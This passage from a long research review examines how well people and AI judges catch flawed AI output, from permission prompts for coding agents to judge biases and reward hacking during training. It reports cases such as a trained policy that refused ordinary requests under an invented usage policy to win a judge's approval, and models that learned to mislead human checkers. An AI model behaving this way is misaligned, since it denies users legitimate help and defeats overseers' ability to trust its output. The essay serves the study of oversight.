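| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The bottom rows suggest that people would catch few of the commands the classifier misses. Testers rejected 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. Also showing a person every command that auto mode allowed would have raised the total caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

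People also caught fewer of the planted commands later in a session, about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two rates come from different people. The testers who reached 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

The study probably understates how well people review prompts in their own work. The testers used an environment built for the experiment, where they had no project of their own to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing in it could do real harm. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. The comparison counts only catches, so a tester who rejected every prompt would have scored 100%. A full comparison would also need both sides' false alarms in the same sessions.

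The classifier also had some advantages. Auto mode goes wrong most often when something resembles consent, and a command dropped into an unrelated task comes with little that does. The classifier's 11% miss rate here is lower than its 17% on real overeager actions, and far lower than in the tests with vague instructions. These objections are unlikely to reverse the result for people who approve prompts by habit, because the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large. They leave open how auto mode compares with someone who reads every command carefully, and Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

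Data from real sessions support the same conclusion, but more weakly. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also depend on what the safety systems flagged, so they are a poor guide to how common such harm is overall.

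### Why people miss rare dangers

Boredom is one explanation for these misses, but psychologists have found another that applies even to short tasks. In visual search experiments, people say whether a target is present, such as a knife in an X-ray of a suitcase. They miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which miss rates rose from 10% to between 30% and 40% when targets became rarer and nothing else changed. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

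Signal detection theory, the standard account of such decisions, separates two possible causes of the prevalence effect. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average evidence a person gets from targets and from harmless items. The criterion is how much evidence the person requires before reporting a target. Caruso and colleagues report that the effect comes mainly from the criterion, because people can still tell targets from other items about as well as before but require more evidence to report one.

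For example, suppose a person has a sensitivity of 2.5 and a criterion halfway between targets and harmless items. They miss 11% of targets and raise false alarms on 11% of harmless items. Moving the criterion by 0.87 standard deviations raises misses to 35% and cuts false alarms to under 2%. If both errors are equally bad, the move makes sense when targets are rare, because nearly every item is harmless, but it makes much less sense when one miss can lead to a deleted database.

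Auto mode's two stages differ in a similar way. The same formulas, applied to the March figures, show that reasoning raised sensitivity from about 2.9 to 3.6, so the classifier got better at telling dangerous actions from safe ones. But the criterion also moved about 0.9 standard deviations towards approval, which is why misses rose. These estimates are rough because misses were measured on only 52 actions and false alarms on a different set.

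A leading model of the prevalence effect includes a quitting threshold, the time a person will search before giving up and answering no. This is the human counterpart of a gate's decision to stop. People who almost never find anything learn to stop searching sooner, even when a search needs more time.

Permission prompts meet the conditions for the effect. Dangerous commands are rare, and a user who approves a hundred prompts without visible harm gets steady feedback that approving is right. This feedback seems to matter. In several experiments that Caruso and colleagues review, including one on spotting road hazards, people became reluctant to report rare targets only when they were told after each trial whether they had been right.

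But the testers missed 86% of the planted commands, far more than the 30% to 40% in those laboratory searches, so something else probably contributed. Wandering attention is a good candidate. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, 2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials, and attribute most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention. Lapses would explain the decline in long sessions, but so would the prevalence effect, since people need time to learn that danger is rare.

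The number and mix of prompts should affect how well people check them. In OpenAI's snapshot, automatic review reduced the prompts that reached the user from 720 to 3. If a larger share of the remaining prompts involves real danger, the prevalence effect predicts that users will catch more of it. They could catch less if they assume the reviewer has already removed everything dangerous, or if the remaining commands are as hard to read as the setup script.

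## How style, tone and prior belief affect how hard an answer seems to check

A command to run a setup script looks harmless whatever the script contains, so people approve it quickly. Written answers can also look easier to check than they are. Researchers study this by changing only an answer's presentation and measuring how the overseer's verdict, confidence or effort changes. A gate uses confidence to decide how much effort to put into checking, but most of these experiments measure only verdicts.

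### The feeling of rightness and hard-to-read fonts

Valerie Thompson and colleagues established that people put less effort into rethinking an answer when they have a strong feeling of rightness about it. They may therefore fail to check a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly enough to feel right. Ball and Richardson describe experiments by Mata (2023) in which people were about as confident in their wrong answers to trick problems, such as the one about the bat and ball, as in their right answers to general knowledge questions.

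If ease makes people stop too early, making a problem harder to read might keep them thinking. Alter, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Overcoming Intuition*. They gave 40 students three trick problems, either in a clear font or in small, pale italics. Of the students who read the clear font, 90% made at least one mistake, compared with 35% of those who read the italics. Alter and colleagues argued that struggling with the text lowered the students' confidence in their first answers, which made them think more carefully.

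The benefit disappeared in larger samples. In *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (2015), Meyer, Frederick and colleagues pooled the original experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it. They found that people took slightly longer over the hard-to-read problems but solved no larger a share of them. Thompson and colleagues had also found, in 2013, that people spent more time on hard-to-read problems with no drop in their feeling of rightness. People may just have spent the extra time making out the letters.

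Evidence still supports the link between how right an answer feels and whether people reconsider it, as well as the effect of how easily an answer comes to mind. The claim that people reason better when text is hard to read has not held up, so developers can't expect reviewers to catch more errors in output that is unpleasant to read. Ball and Richardson describe a related proposal, that people reason better in a foreign language because tempting wrong answers feel less right in it, but the evidence for this is limited so far.

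### When the wrong answer is better written

Overseers can usually read the text of an answer easily, but they may trust an elaborate answer more than a plain one. Li and colleagues tested this on GPT-6 and on JEV, the inexpensive judge that returns only probabilities. They used 500 prompts from RM-Bench, a benchmark that has a right and a wrong answer to each prompt, each written in three styles from plain to elaborate. Pairing every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine pairs per prompt. The styles match in three pairs, the right answer is more elaborate in three, and the wrong answer is more elaborate in three.

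When the two answers matched in style, JEV chose the right one 85.4% of the time. When the wrong answer was more elaborate, JEV's accuracy fell to 76.6%, while GPT-6's fell only from 91.8% to 90.1%. JEV's confidence also became less useful for finding its errors, as its AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.76. Among verdicts with at least 0.9 confidence, 7.9% were wrong when the wrong answer was more elaborate, compared with 1.5% when the right answer was.

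For a gate, the drop in error detection matters more than the drop in accuracy. A loss of 8.8 points means 88 extra errors in every 1,000 pairs. If JEV had low confidence in all 88, the gate would escalate them, and a second judge that was 90% accurate would leave about nine uncorrected. The overseer would run more deep checks but lose little accuracy. The gate would accept all 88 errors if JEV had high confidence in them.

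The results were closer to the good case. At a threshold of 0.9, the gate would have accepted 720 of the 1,500 pairs with an elaborate wrong answer, including 57 of JEV's roughly 350 errors. The cascade would have been one point less accurate than GPT-6 alone on the 1,500 pairs, but slightly more accurate on pairs with matching styles.

Most of the accepted errors had a confidence between 0.9 and 0.99. In that range, JEV was wrong on 14% of the pairs with an elaborate wrong answer and 5% of the pairs with matching styles. Raising the threshold to 0.99 would have brought accuracy back to GPT-6's level but sent 76% of the pairs with an elaborate wrong answer to GPT-6. Because the wrong answer isn't identified in advance, the overseer would have to apply the stricter threshold to ordinary pairs too.

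JEV's preference for elaborate writing can also help it. On chat prompts, JEV scored 10 points higher than GPT-6 when the right answer was more elaborate and 9 points lower when the wrong answer was. With an elaborate wrong answer, JEV fell furthest behind on tasks where the judge had to work something out, trailing GPT-6 by 22 points on code and 23 on mathematics.

Length alone probably doesn't explain this. On JudgeBench pairs whose answers differed clearly in length, JEV chose the longer answer 46% of the time, slightly less often than the longer answer was right. But elaborate answers in RM-Bench are also longer, so the style test can't fully separate the effect of style from that of length.

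### Length, citations and tone

It is no longer safe to assume that judges prefer longer answers, although early studies found that they did. Of the five judges tested in *Judging the Judges* (2026), three preferred padded answers, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude preferred the shorter ones. When the shorter answer was incomplete, all five chose the complete one at least 88% of the time.

In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) measured judges' confidence as well as their verdicts. They compared eight models that return only probabilities, including JEV, with seven language models, five of them from 2026. Each judge chose between two answers before and after a change in presentation, such as padding, an invented citation, or a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. Lukassen and colleagues also sent each original prompt twice to subtract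 the verdict changes that happened by chance.

All five 2026 language models tended to favor an answer less when it was padded. The probability-only models also tended to favor an answer less when it had a citation. Their median accuracy was 66% without a citation, 81% when the worse answer had one and 41% when the better answer did. This may partly be good judgment, because the citations were invented and some were implausible. Judges might treat real sources differently.

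An emotional tone had the largest effect. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered a typical probability-only model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Both answers in these pairs were correct, and the better one was only clearer and more coherent. Emotional rewriting can make an answer less clear, so tone may not explain the whole drop.

In most of these tests, presentation was much more likely to change a verdict when the model's confidence was low. About 30% of verdicts with confidence below 0.6 changed, compared with 3% of those above 0.9, so a confidence gate would have escalated many of the verdicts that presentation could change. But emotional tone and citations on the better answer changed even confident verdicts. Well-calibrated models could also be biased.

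Escalating to a second judge may not correct these errors. In Lukassen and colleagues' study, the probability-only models and the 2026 language models tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts. GPT-6's small loss on RM-Bench is more encouraging, so a second judge probably helps with some kinds of style more than others.

Presentation can also affect a gate without changing the verdict. In the tests of citations and emotional tone, the median probability-only model's probability moved by more than 10 percentage points on about a fifth of the prompts while its verdict stayed the same. A shift that large is enough to cross a gate's threshold. When the probability is used as a reward, such shifts also give the policy an incentive to change its style, even if no verdict changes.

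In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven AI judges score answers from 1 to 10 after changes such as an added citation or a claim about who wrote the answer. Unfavourable cues lowered scores more than favourable ones raised them. In three open models, such changes shifted the activations in consistent directions, and reversing the shift restored the original scores.

A simple formula based on these activations also predicted which scores would drop. Its AUROC was 0.82 on three held-out benchmarks, compared with about 0.63 for a method that used only the text. A gate could use this information, but Xu and colleagues measured scores rather than confidence, so it is unclear how much the activations would add to a confidence score.

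### Confident wording and plausible explanations

Sounding confident can also help an answer. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) made one of two answers more assertive and measured the effect on several judges' verdicts and explanations. The outcome shifted towards the assertive answer by at most 2 percentage points under the most resistant judging procedure and by 8 to 14 under the most susceptible. The paper attributes the shift to criteria such as fluency and authority, which assertive wording helps an answer meet.

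People, too, report fewer errors when an explanation sounds confident. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one explanation by an AI model of its moral judgment about a picture and a short description. The explanation had a hedged, neutral or confident tone, and participants said whether it contained an error. They reported an error 50% of the time when the tone was hedged, 47% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. Their trust in the model and agreement with its judgment hardly changed with tone, so asking them how much they trusted the model would not have revealed this effect.

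These percentages seem to include explanations without errors, because people flagged about 58% of the flawed ones on average. Confident wording may therefore have made people less willing to report any error, rather than less able to tell good explanations from bad ones. Park and colleagues measured how often people reported errors but did not measure how hard they looked for them.

The kind of flaw mattered more than the tone. People flagged 69% of the explanations that contradicted themselves and 66% of those with invented details, but only 39% of those that left out an important step. Omissions were also the hardest flaw for six AI models to find. An omission leaves nothing that looks wrong, which may be why explanations with missing steps read so well. The GPT-4o solution that overlooked the case of two 2s had this kind of flaw. Omissions were also the most common error in the unaltered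 AI-written explanations that Park and colleagues examined.

Adding an explanation can make a judge more confident in the same answer. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, had 14 models judge answers to questions about images. The judges chose from four verdicts, from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct", so the test also gave a rough measure of their confidence. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers when there was no explanation, but only 30% when a plain explanation said why the answer was supposedly right. Arguments based on 41 persuasion techniques misled the judges no more than the plain explanation did.

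The judges also rejected fewer correct answers (13%, down from 23%). In signal detection terms, their criterion moved towards acceptance, but their sensitivity did not clearly change. Overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points, because accepting more correct answers made up for most of the extra misses. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore have overlooked a 13-point drop in the share of wrong answers caught.

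This shift could defeat a gate that escalates only doubtful verdicts. Of the wrong answers that judges called "definitely incorrect" without an explanation, they accepted 36% to 39% when given a plausible one. They called 23% "definitely correct", and the gate would let those through. When generic filler replaced the explanation, they called only 7% "definitely correct", so most of the effect came from support for the particular answer.

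Many of these judges could not have answered the questions themselves. On average, they got 52% right. On a separate set of easy questions, which they answered correctly 93% of the time, persuasive explanations lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected only from 84% to 77%. In the main test, two of the six proprietary models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers with explanations than without. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) found that, on written questions, weak judges often accepted wrong answers that came with fluent reasoning, while strong judges made some use of the reasoning as evidence but could still be misled.

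### Does presentation change how hard a judge looks?

None of these studies of judges measured whether a confident or polished answer makes a judge think less. The closest evidence comes from experiments that changed the amount of reasoning directly or measured it in other tasks.

Jayarao and colleagues turned reasoning on and off to test how effort affects judgments, not what leads a judge to make more effort. When an answer was padded, small judges' consistency rose from 74% without reasoning to 83% with it. This suggests that a deep check can partly undo the effect of style, provided the gate triggers one.

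*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) is less encouraging. It tested cognitive biases in four families of models, with reasoning limits of up to 8,192 tokens. No reasoning model was less biased than its non-reasoning counterpart, and bias did not reliably fall as models reasoned for longer. The models weren't judging answers, so both results can be right. Rereading a padded answer may show that the padding adds nothing, while other biases may affect the reasoning itself.

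A judge's own wording may also affect its confidence. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) linked changes in models' confidence to expressions of confidence in their reasoning, but not consistently to the reasoning's length. If this also applies to judges, a longer check may not make a judge less sure of a wrong verdict.

*Value Leakage* (2026) measured effort as an outcome. Models estimated quantities for which a result on one side of a threshold was bad by the model's own values. When their first estimate fell on the bad side, most models reasoned for longer and made more separate estimates before answering. In most models, longer reasoning was associated with less biased answers, but the paper warns against concluding that it reduced the bias, because the models had chosen when to reason longer. A judge might likewise accept a welcome verdict quickly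 and recheck an unwelcome one, but the paper did not test this.

### Prior belief and where people look

An overseer may also have an opinion about an answer before checking it, and a model can form one simply because the answer appears to be its own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared models' confidence in answers attributed in the conversation to either the model or the user. The models were consistently more confident in answers attributed to them. For some wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when they were attributed to the user but as high as 60% when they were attributed to the model. A model checking its own work may therefore judge a deep check less necessary than if the same work came from someone else.

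For people, the important belief may be that the AI usually knows better. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions more accurately than people or the model alone, which suggested that people could find the model's mistakes by questioning it. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the data and suggested a simpler explanation, that people may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and accepted the model's answer when they didn't.

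On factual questions, people who answered correctly had sent the model fewer messages (4.5 on average) than people who answered incorrectly (5.6), and people who sent none did best. This is only indirect evidence for the simpler explanation, because people may send more messages when a question is hard. The number of messages made no significant difference on questions about long stories, which people knew little about because they had no time to read them in full.

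Such a strategy can produce good results with almost no scrutiny. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and a person knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest. The person alone gets 70% right, and a model gets 75% right whether or not the person knows the answer. Together they get 85%, because the person answers the 40% they know and the model gets three quarters of the other 60% right. The person corrects every model error on the questions they know, but no others.

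If the model then learns everything the person knows, it gets 85% right by itself and the person corrects nothing. The remaining errors are all on questions where the person defers. Because the person relies on a feeling of knowing to decide which answers to check, their attention goes to the questions where they need the least help.

In a study by Recchia and colleagues, people who researched questions online after seeing GPT-4's answers were right about as often as if they had accepted every answer. The 106 freelancers answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. They first gave the probability of each answer, then saw GPT-4's answer and were told that it was right most of the time. After about 20 minutes of online research per question, they gave their final probabilities. They ended up with the right answer about 74% of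 the time, while GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions.

The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research had some value. But many people assumed the answer was confirmed because they found nothing that contradicted it. One wrote that they had found nothing that "specifically disputed" the AI's answer and could only conclude that it was correct.

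Finding no contradiction is strong evidence for an answer only if the search would probably have found one had the answer been wrong. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and research never seems to contradict a right answer. If the research would expose half of all wrong answers, finding nothing should raise the probability to about 86%. If it would expose only a tenth, the probability should rise to about 77%. People researching unfamiliar law or surgery were probably closer to the second case, so a long search that found nothing should have changed their minds very little.

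Half of the freelancers also received research questions from GPT-4 to help them check its answer, but they did no better than the others. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts thought only 39% of its research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

Showing people arguments for both answers worked somewhat better. In an earlier experiment with 192 people, those who could talk to a model got 69% of questions right, and those who also saw arguments for both answers got 73%. The model alone got 75%. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the longer first version of the paper, reports that the arguments improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong.

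## Why training against a judge can favour flawed answers that seem easy

In most of the experiments on style and tone, researchers deliberately made flawed answers look better. Training may have the same effect without anyone intending it, because it makes accepted answers more likely. If the overseer accepts flawed answers that seem easy to check more often than flawed answers that look doubtful, the first kind will make up a growing share of the model's flawed answers.

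This argument has four premises. The gate responds to features that the policy controls, such as wording and layout. The quick check misses some flaws that a deep check would catch. Training rewards acceptance, whether or not the answer deserved it. Finally, the policy sometimes produces easy-looking flawed answers by chance. Without any intent, a policy can come to favour flaws that its overseer misses, much as bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic.

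### Selection among the thousand answers

Suppose the gate escalates a flawed answer with probability e, the quick check misses the flaw with probability q, and the deep check misses it with probability d. The overseer then accepts the answer with probability

(1 − e)q + ed

In the example of the thousand answers, the quick check misses 40% of flaws and the deep check misses 10%. Suppose that 90 of the 100 flawed answers look doubtful and the gate always escalates them to a deep check, while the other 10 look easy and get only the quick check. The overseer would then accept 9 doubtful-looking flawed answers and 4 easy-looking ones. If each round of training taught the policy to imitate only accepted answers, the easy-looking share of flawed answers would rise from 10% to 31% after one round, 64% after two and 88% after three. The quick check misses both kinds equally often, so the gate alone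 causes the change. If the gate escalated answers at random, the share would stay at 10%.

Training also favours flaws that the quick check tends to miss, so the quick check's catch rate should fall. The table shows what happens if it falls from 60% to 40% while the deep check still catches 90%.

| How the overseer chooses 200 answers for deep checks | Flawed answers among the 200 | Total caught if quick checks catch 60% | Total caught if quick checks catch 40% |
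|---|---|---|---|
| By a good gate | 80 | 84 | 80 |
| At random | 20 | 66 | 50 |
| By a bad gate | 5 | 61.5 | 42.5 |

In the worst case, deep checks catch 4.5 flaws and quick checks catch 38 of the other 95. If the policy adapted until a good gate had become a bad one, the total number of flaws caught would drop from 84 to 42.5. The overseer would then reject about half as many flawed answers, which would look like progress even though the policy was making just as many mistakes.

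A reasonable overseer accepts sound answers more often than any kind of flawed answer. On problems that the policy can often solve, training should therefore make all flaws rarer, including the easy-looking ones. The selection of easy-looking flaws matters most on problems where the policy seldom finds a sound answer, because training then mainly favours some flawed answers over others. The example assumes problems of this kind, since it holds the number of flaws at 100.

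### Which flaws a policy exploits first

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested whether researchers can predict which flaws training will amplify. Lyu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model (1.5 billion parameters) on mathematics problems, with an AI judge's verdicts as the only reward. The flaws were 14 kinds of empty answer, which contain no real mathematics but which some judges mark as correct. The six judges they measured still had a balanced accuracy of at least 93% on the model's ordinary answers.

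They predicted that the policy would first exploit the flaw with the highest exposure, which is the number of rewards it can expect to earn per training step:

exposure = N × p × f

Here N is the number of answers per step (256 in this study), p is the share of the policy's answers that have the flaw, and f is the share of those flawed answers that the judge accepts. For example, a flaw that appears in 4% of answers and that the judge accepts 60% of the time earns about six rewards per step. A flaw that appears in only 0.3% of answers earns about 0.7, even if the judge accepts it 90% of the time.

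The policy learned to exploit a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs. The flaw it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, but the judge accepted that flaw most often in only 6. In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues chose pairs of flaws for which exposure and one of its two factors gave different predictions, and exposure predicted the outcome correctly every time. Acceptance alone was still useful for predicting whether the policy would exploit a flaw at all (AUROC 0.94, versus 0.97 for exposure).

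All the exploitation in the main runs happened on hard problems, which the model had solved only once or twice in eight attempts before training, and none on problems it had solved five to seven times. The likely reason is how the training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), turns verdicts into changes in the policy.

GRPO compares answers to the same problem. In this study the policy wrote eight answers to each problem, and each got a reward of 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the answer's advantage, which determines how strongly training pushes the policy towards it or away from it. If the judge accepts a share a of the eight answers, the advantage of each accepted answer is

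√(7(1 − a) / 8a)

If the judge accepts only one of the eight answers, that answer has an advantage of about 2.5. If it accepts six, each of them has an advantage of about 0.5. Early in training, the judges that the policy could exploit accepted roughly 20% of answers to hard problems and 65% of answers to easy ones. An empty answer accepted on a hard problem therefore had about 2.6 times the advantage of one accepted on an easy problem.

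Rejected answers have negative advantages, so a flaw becomes more common only if the judge accepts answers containing it more often than it accepts the policy's answers on average. If the judge accepts 60% of answers with a flaw, the flaw will spread when the average acceptance rate is 20% but slowly disappear when it is 65%.

These results favour gates that use problem difficulty, since a policy can't make a problem easier by rewording its answer. But the estimate of difficulty has to be independent of the judge's verdicts. If developers estimate difficulty from how often the judge accepts the policy's answers, a hard problem will start to look easy as soon as the policy finds an empty answer that the judge accepts.

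Exposure at the start of training predicts only which flaw comes first. Once that flaw fills most of a group, the group's average acceptance rate approaches the flaw's own, so only a flaw that the judge accepts even more often can gain on it. In four runs, the flaw that came first was the one in its pair that the judge accepted less often, and in three of those runs the other flaw had replaced it by the end. Common flaws may therefore come first and later give way to the flaws that the judge accepts most often.

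The study also contains the best evidence against the premise that the flaws arise by chance. Before Lyu and colleagues intervened, only 19 of the model's 174,760 answers were empty in these ways. Even if a judge had accepted them all, they would have earned about 0.03 rewards per step, roughly 70 times fewer than any flaw the policy exploited first. The researchers therefore added empty answers to the examples the model imitated before the main training. Three comparison runs without these additions showed no exploitation in 300 steps.

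Empty answers are extreme, however. Models also make ordinary mistakes without any seeding, such as overlooking a case, as GPT-4o did in its answer about the primes. Lyu and colleagues did not study such mistakes, so it is unclear whether exposure predicts their spread equally well.

### Errors that training does not amplify

Training against a judge doesn't always favour answers that benefit from its mistakes. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, which came from AI judges, programs that compare answers, and tests that run code. They conclude that an error does the most harm when the model being trained can find and reproduce it, and that the overall error rate matters less.

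Random errors mostly slow learning. If misses and false alarms don't depend on what an answer contains, the average reward for a sound answer exceeds that for a flawed one by

1 − miss rate − false alarm rate

With 30% misses and 20% false alarms, the difference is 0.5, so training gets half the signal but still pushes the model in the right direction. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers reversed all the rewards on 40% of the questions. A Qwen model still improved from 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% without the reversals. Other models are more fragile, and a Llama model collapsed when 30% of the rewards were wrong.

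Errors that depend on a repeatable feature can do much more damage. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) built such errors into a checker for arithmetic problems. Gupta and Joshi report that when the checker accepted any answer containing a certain word, accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for normal training. When a feature worked only half the time, the model being trained did not exploit it. The paper found that the harm depended mainly on how often the model showed the rewarded behaviour at the start of training and how well that behaviour matched the true goal.

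A checker with a lower error rate before training can even lead to worse results. In another of the paper's tests, the checker accepted numbers close to the correct answer. Accepting them on only one side of the answer, rather than both, halved the range of wrong numbers that got through but led to worse results. The paper suggests that a one-sided error steadily pushes the model towards guessing too high or too low.

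Naturally occurring errors may be harder to exploit than planted ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied a standard set of programming tasks whose tests are too weak to catch some wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi report that these weak tests inflated the reward during training but hardly affected accuracy on new tasks, and that undeserved reward did not grow over 800 steps. Exploiting a gap in one task's tests probably doesn't help with the next task, so the policy had no general habit to learn. Confident wording or an elaborate layout can be reused on any problem, so training could more plausibly exploit judging errors caused by style.

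### What people accepted after feedback training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that feedback training can make flaws harder for people to catch. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Most of the rewards came from models that imitated human judgments. For programs, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests for its task, out of an average of 34. People checking programs in a pilot study each wrote roughly two simple tests, so this reward imitated their quick check reasonably well.

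After training, human approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models were hardly more accurate. The table shows how often people accepted wrong answers, counting only items the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model trained on this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
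| Questions, with a reward model trained on general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, with the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People also became more confident in their mistakes. They more often gave wrong answers to the reading questions the maximum confidence of 100%, and more often gave wrong programs 75%. The payment scheme discouraged them from choosing 50%, so these ratings are only a rough guide to their beliefs. Still, a confidence gate would have escalated fewer flawed answers after training than before.

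The programs show how training can favour flaws that a quick check misses. The original model's wrong programs usually failed the first test a person wrote, while the trained model's wrong programs could pass every test the person wrote. In one example, the person checking the trained model's program found no failure, although it passed only 27% of the full tests, compared with 58% for the original model's program. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for correctness instead, the models misled people far less often, which suggests that the problem came from flaws in the reward rather than from training in general.

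However, the study doesn't show that people checked less. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests. On the reading questions, they used the full three minutes both before and after the model's training, so the time limit may have hidden any change. The trained model's wrong programs were also more complicated and harder to read, so they didn't look easy. In the formula, q went up, but there is no sign that people would have chosen to examine these programs less.

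### Undeserved credit during training

Wen and colleagues compared models before and after training. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tracked a model during training. Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The team trained a Qwen model on medical and science questions, with a judge that marked each answer against a list of criteria. Every 25 steps, three stronger models checked the criteria that the judge had newly credited. A credit counted as wrong only if all three rejected it.

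With a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, the share of newly credited answers that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a stronger judge, gpt-oss-120B, the share did not rise, staying between 15% and 28%. Training against a judge therefore doesn't inevitably favour flawed answers, and a better check can limit the effect.

The weak judge's scores kept climbing after the stronger models' scores had levelled off. On a separate medical test, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, so some of what it learned late in training was harmful. Running out of real improvements could also raise the share of wrong credits, but it would not by itself explain this decline.

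Training mostly made existing kinds of flaws more common rather than more inventive, as the selection argument predicts. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted about 53,000 cases where a judge wrongly gave credit into three groups of similar size: answers that met only part of a criterion, answers that left a required point unstated, and answers that discussed something related but different. These proportions hardly changed during training and were similar for both judges.

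Even the strong judge could not catch flaws that the criteria left out. Judges using the criteria preferred the model trained with the strong judge to the original model, but judges without the criteria preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. Longer reasoning can't supply a missing criterion, just as it couldn't supply the limits that users of coding agents left unstated.

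### When the deep check can be fooled too

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether reasoning protects a judge. They used gpt-oss-120b as the reference judge and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate it, some with written reasoning and some without. They then used rewards from each small judge to train a policy to follow general instructions, and scored the results with the reference judge.

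Policies trained with judges that didn't reason eventually got nearly perfect scores from those judges, while their scores from the reference judge collapsed. Policies trained with reasoning judges got high scores from both their own judges and the reference judge. But one of them, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, had learned to decline ordinary requests, invent a usage policy that forbade them, and then praise its own refusal. Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 of its answers and found this pattern in all of them.

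The trick also worked on judges not used in training. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, the Llama model beat the baseline answers about 90% of the time. Liu and colleagues rewrote the reference judge's instructions to target the trick, but the judge still accepted it. Nobody had planted the trick in the policy's training data. Scores from the reference judge rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, which suggests that the policy found a successful strategy through long exploration. Exploitable answers were rare in Lyu and colleagues' runs, but that is less reassuring because those runs lasted only 300 steps.

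One experiment gives some support to the premise that quick checks are easier to exploit. Liu and colleagues trained three versions of a judge, which used about 43, 200 and 980 tokens of reasoning per answer. Policies trained against the 43-token judge reached high rewards sooner than those trained against the 200-token judge, and their scores from the reference judge then fell further. Policies trained against the 980-token judge got the highest reference scores, but the reference judge could be fooled, so their answers may not have been better.

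If a deep check misses the same flaws as the quick check, training doesn't reward the policy for avoiding the deep check. Selection would still favour flaws that both checks miss, so the deep check's catch rate on the thousand answers would fall below 90%.

A quick check can also get worse at catching flaws simply because the policy improves. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, had GPT-4o-mini check school mathematics answers from Qwen models of different sizes. It accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the smallest model, but 55% of those from a model with 14 billion parameters. These models had not trained against the checker, so selection can't explain the difference. Zhou and colleagues also found that stronger models' mistakes are harder to catch. A falling catch rate during training therefore doesn't by itself show that the policy has adapted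 to its judge.

In the same study, GPT-4o-mini accepted 42% of a 7-billion-parameter model's wrong answers on harder problems, while two stronger checkers accepted 5% to 9%. One of the two, GPT-4.1, rejected 46% of all answers although only 39% were wrong, so it missed fewer wrong answers but also rejected more correct ones.

Rajput and colleagues also retrained the 7-billion-parameter model repeatedly on corrected versions of the answers that GPT-4o-mini rejected. The true error rate in the answers that users would have received rose from 14% to as high as 32%, while the checker's estimate stayed near 3%. This was a single run, and the model learned from corrections rather than from flawed answers the checker had accepted, so it isn't evidence that training selects for flaws the checker misses. It does show that an overseer's estimated error rate can stay steady while the answers get much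 worse.

### Does a policy learn to avoid deep checks?

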